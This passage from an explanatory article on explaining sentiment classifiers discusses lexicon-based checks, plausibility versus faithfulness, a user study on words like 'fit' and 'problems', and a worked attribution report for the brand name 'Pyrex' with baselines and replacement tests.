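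Lexicons are also wrong about words whose sentiment depends on the product. *Detecting Domain Polarity-Changes of Words in a Sentiment Lexicon* (2020) gives the example of "crush", which is negative in a general lexicon but is praise for a machine that crushes ice. A filter that requires scores to agree with the lexicon would discard a correct explanation.

Choosing the method whose scores best match words that people have highlighted has the same effect, but less openly. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, show that such a comparison can penalize a correct explanation. They used a linear classifier of handwritten digits, in which each pixel's exact contribution is known, and changed one weight for each digit so that the top left pixel always had the largest contribution. Accuracy stayed at 79.51%. The share of images in which the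 highest-scoring pixel lay on the digit fell from 100% to zero, although the explanation was exactly right both times. The extra pixel raised the scores for all ten digits equally, so an explanation of why the model chose one digit over another could reasonably leave it out. Wang and Wang conclude that when an explanation disagrees with what people expect, the fault is in the model, and that the purpose of explanations is to find such disagreements.

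Researchers can also train a model to give more plausible explanations. In *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation*, Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues (2025) added terms to the training objective that concentrated attention, brought it closer to a simple heuristic, or brought it closer to human annotations. All three methods made the attention maps somewhat more plausible, but specific instructions to the annotators could make the classifier less accurate.

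An explanation can become more plausible without a change in what the model relies on. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (November 2026), a study of image classifiers, found that training on explanations could reduce reliance on some shortcuts, such as a patch clearly separate from the object. But gains in plausibility followed a different pattern, and depended mainly on whether the training objective acted directly on the explanation. For a review classifier, the replacement test is therefore worth repeating after such training, even if "Pyrex" is no longer at the top of the list.

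*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats pursuing plausibility as an ethical issue, because a plausible explanation persuades people whether or not the model is right. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and a convincing but unfaithful explanation for it. They think this may be the worst case, since the judge would act on reasons the model didn't use.

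### What helped people understand "fit" and "problems"

Some words look wrong in an explanation but are there for an understandable reason. In reviews of car parts, "fit" predicts a negative label. People expect a part to fit and rarely mention it when it does, so the word appears mostly in complaints. "Problems" predicts a positive label in product reviews because satisfied customers write "no more problems" or "without any problems".

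Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, tested ways of explaining such words on 300 people recruited online. For each of five Amazon product categories, they trained a logistic regression on 200,000 reviews, half with one star and half with five. From the 200 most positive and 200 most negative words in each category, they selected those that would surprise people. The language model BART estimated which sentiment each word would suggest, and its estimates for 600 words correlated at 0.91 with the participants' guesses. A developer could therefore use a language model to decide which words in an explanation need a comment.

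Each participant then judged four of the surprising words. They decided which label the word predicted, listed situations in which a reviewer might use it that way, and stated whether an AI system should treat it as strong evidence. One group of 50 saw only the word. The other five groups, also of 50, saw some context from the training data:

- a pie chart of the label shares among reviews with the word
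- 25 positive and 25 negative reviews that contained it
- up to five common phrases for each label, with sample reviews
- the reviews together with the pie chart
- the phrases together with the pie chart

Without context, participants chose the right label half the time, no better than guessing. The table shows which kinds of context led to a statistically significant improvement.

| Context | Right label | Right label and accepted as strong evidence | Valid situations |
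|---|---|---|---|
| Label shares | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reviews | No | Yes | Yes |
| Phrases | Yes | No | Yes |
| Reviews and label shares | Yes | Yes | No |
| Phrases and label shares | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the combination of phrases and label shares helped on all three measures. Both combinations also made people rate the system as more understandable, helpful and trustworthy, but the pie chart alone did not. None of the five raised people's confidence in their answers.

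The pie chart result matters most for the design of explanations. People who saw only the label shares accepted the word as strong evidence but were no better at explaining why. Qu and colleagues warn that numbers alone may persuade people who don't understand a model that it is doing the right thing. They also cite an experiment in which researchers highlighted random words in reviews, and participants invented reasons why those words predicted the sentiment.

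The study has a limitation that matters for words like "Pyrex". Qu and colleagues included only words whose removal significantly lowered the classifier's performance, and always counted "yes" as the correct answer to whether the system should rely on them. A brand name that works as a shortcut could meet that condition, and a participant who sensibly objected to it would have been marked wrong. The results therefore show only what helps people understand an association, and whether the same things help people reject one remains untested in this study.

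A good reason for an association doesn't justify every use of it. A bag-of-words classifier with a negative weight for "fit" also lowers the score of "a perfect fit". The phrases explain how the word got its weight, but a replacement test is still needed to find where the weight causes errors.

Better performance by users also does not prove that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its prediction is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, although the highlights never reflected the model's reasoning.

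### A report for "Pyrex"

A useful report presents the score, the data and the test separately, and includes the phrases that helped people in the study. The figures below are illustrative. The counts come from the pooled dataset, and the classifier is an invented bag-of-words model with a weight of 0.89 for "Pyrex".

| Entry | Report for "Pyrex" |
|---|---|
| Attribution score | +0.89 in log-odds for one review (weight times count, compared with an empty text) |
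| Association in all the data | 70% of 500 reviews with the word are positive, compared with 50% of all 10,000 |
| Association within the product group | 70% of glassware reviews are positive, with or without the word |
| Typical phrases | Positive: "my Pyrex still looks new". Negative: "the Pyrex cracked in the oven" |
| Effect of replacement | The log-odds fall by 0.19 with a rival glassware brand and by 1.59 with a toaster brand |
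| Effect of insertion | 6 of 50 negative reviews become positive when the brand name is added |
| Judgement | A fault in a classifier that reads opinions |
| Reason | The brand name does not change what the reviewer thinks of the dish, and it leads the classifier to miss complaints |

The two rows on association provide most of the explanation. The first shows that the link between the word and praise exists in the data, and the second shows that this link comes from the product group. Without the second row, a reader would probably conclude that Pyrex dishes are better than other glassware. The two replacements also show that most of the effect comes from the category and little from the brand.

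The judgement needs a reason because it depends on the task. The same numbers could lead to a different judgement if the task were to forecast star ratings. For a suppressor such as "Britain", the association rows would show no difference in label shares, and the reason would refer to the phrase "Great Britain".

#### Stating the baseline

An explanation should state the baseline with the score, because the score measures something different under each baseline. Suppose the classifier also has a weight of 0.50 for "dish", which occurs in 60% of glassware reviews, while "Pyrex" occurs in 10%. In a review that contains both words, their illustrative scores are as follows.

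| Baseline | Question that the score answers | "Pyrex" | "dish" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty text | How much does the word add to the output? | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| Glassware reviews | How much does the word set this review apart from other glassware reviews? | 0.80 | 0.20 |

A brand manager who asks why one glassware review scored more positive than the rest should use the glassware baseline, but someone who suspects that the classifier favours glassware in general should use the empty text.

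When the baseline is a set of real reviews, words that are absent from the review being explained also get scores. If "casserole" has a weight of 0.60 and occurs in 30% of glassware reviews, its absence contributes −0.18. A chart of only the words in the review omits these scores, so its bars will not add up to the difference between the review and the baseline. The explanation should give the total for absent words on a separate line.

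Few people will read an eight-row table for every word, so the explanation should show a short comment next to the score and link to the table. For "Pyrex", the comment could be: "This brand name raises the score because glassware reviews in the training data were mostly positive. The name does not express praise, and complaints that mention it may be mislabelled."
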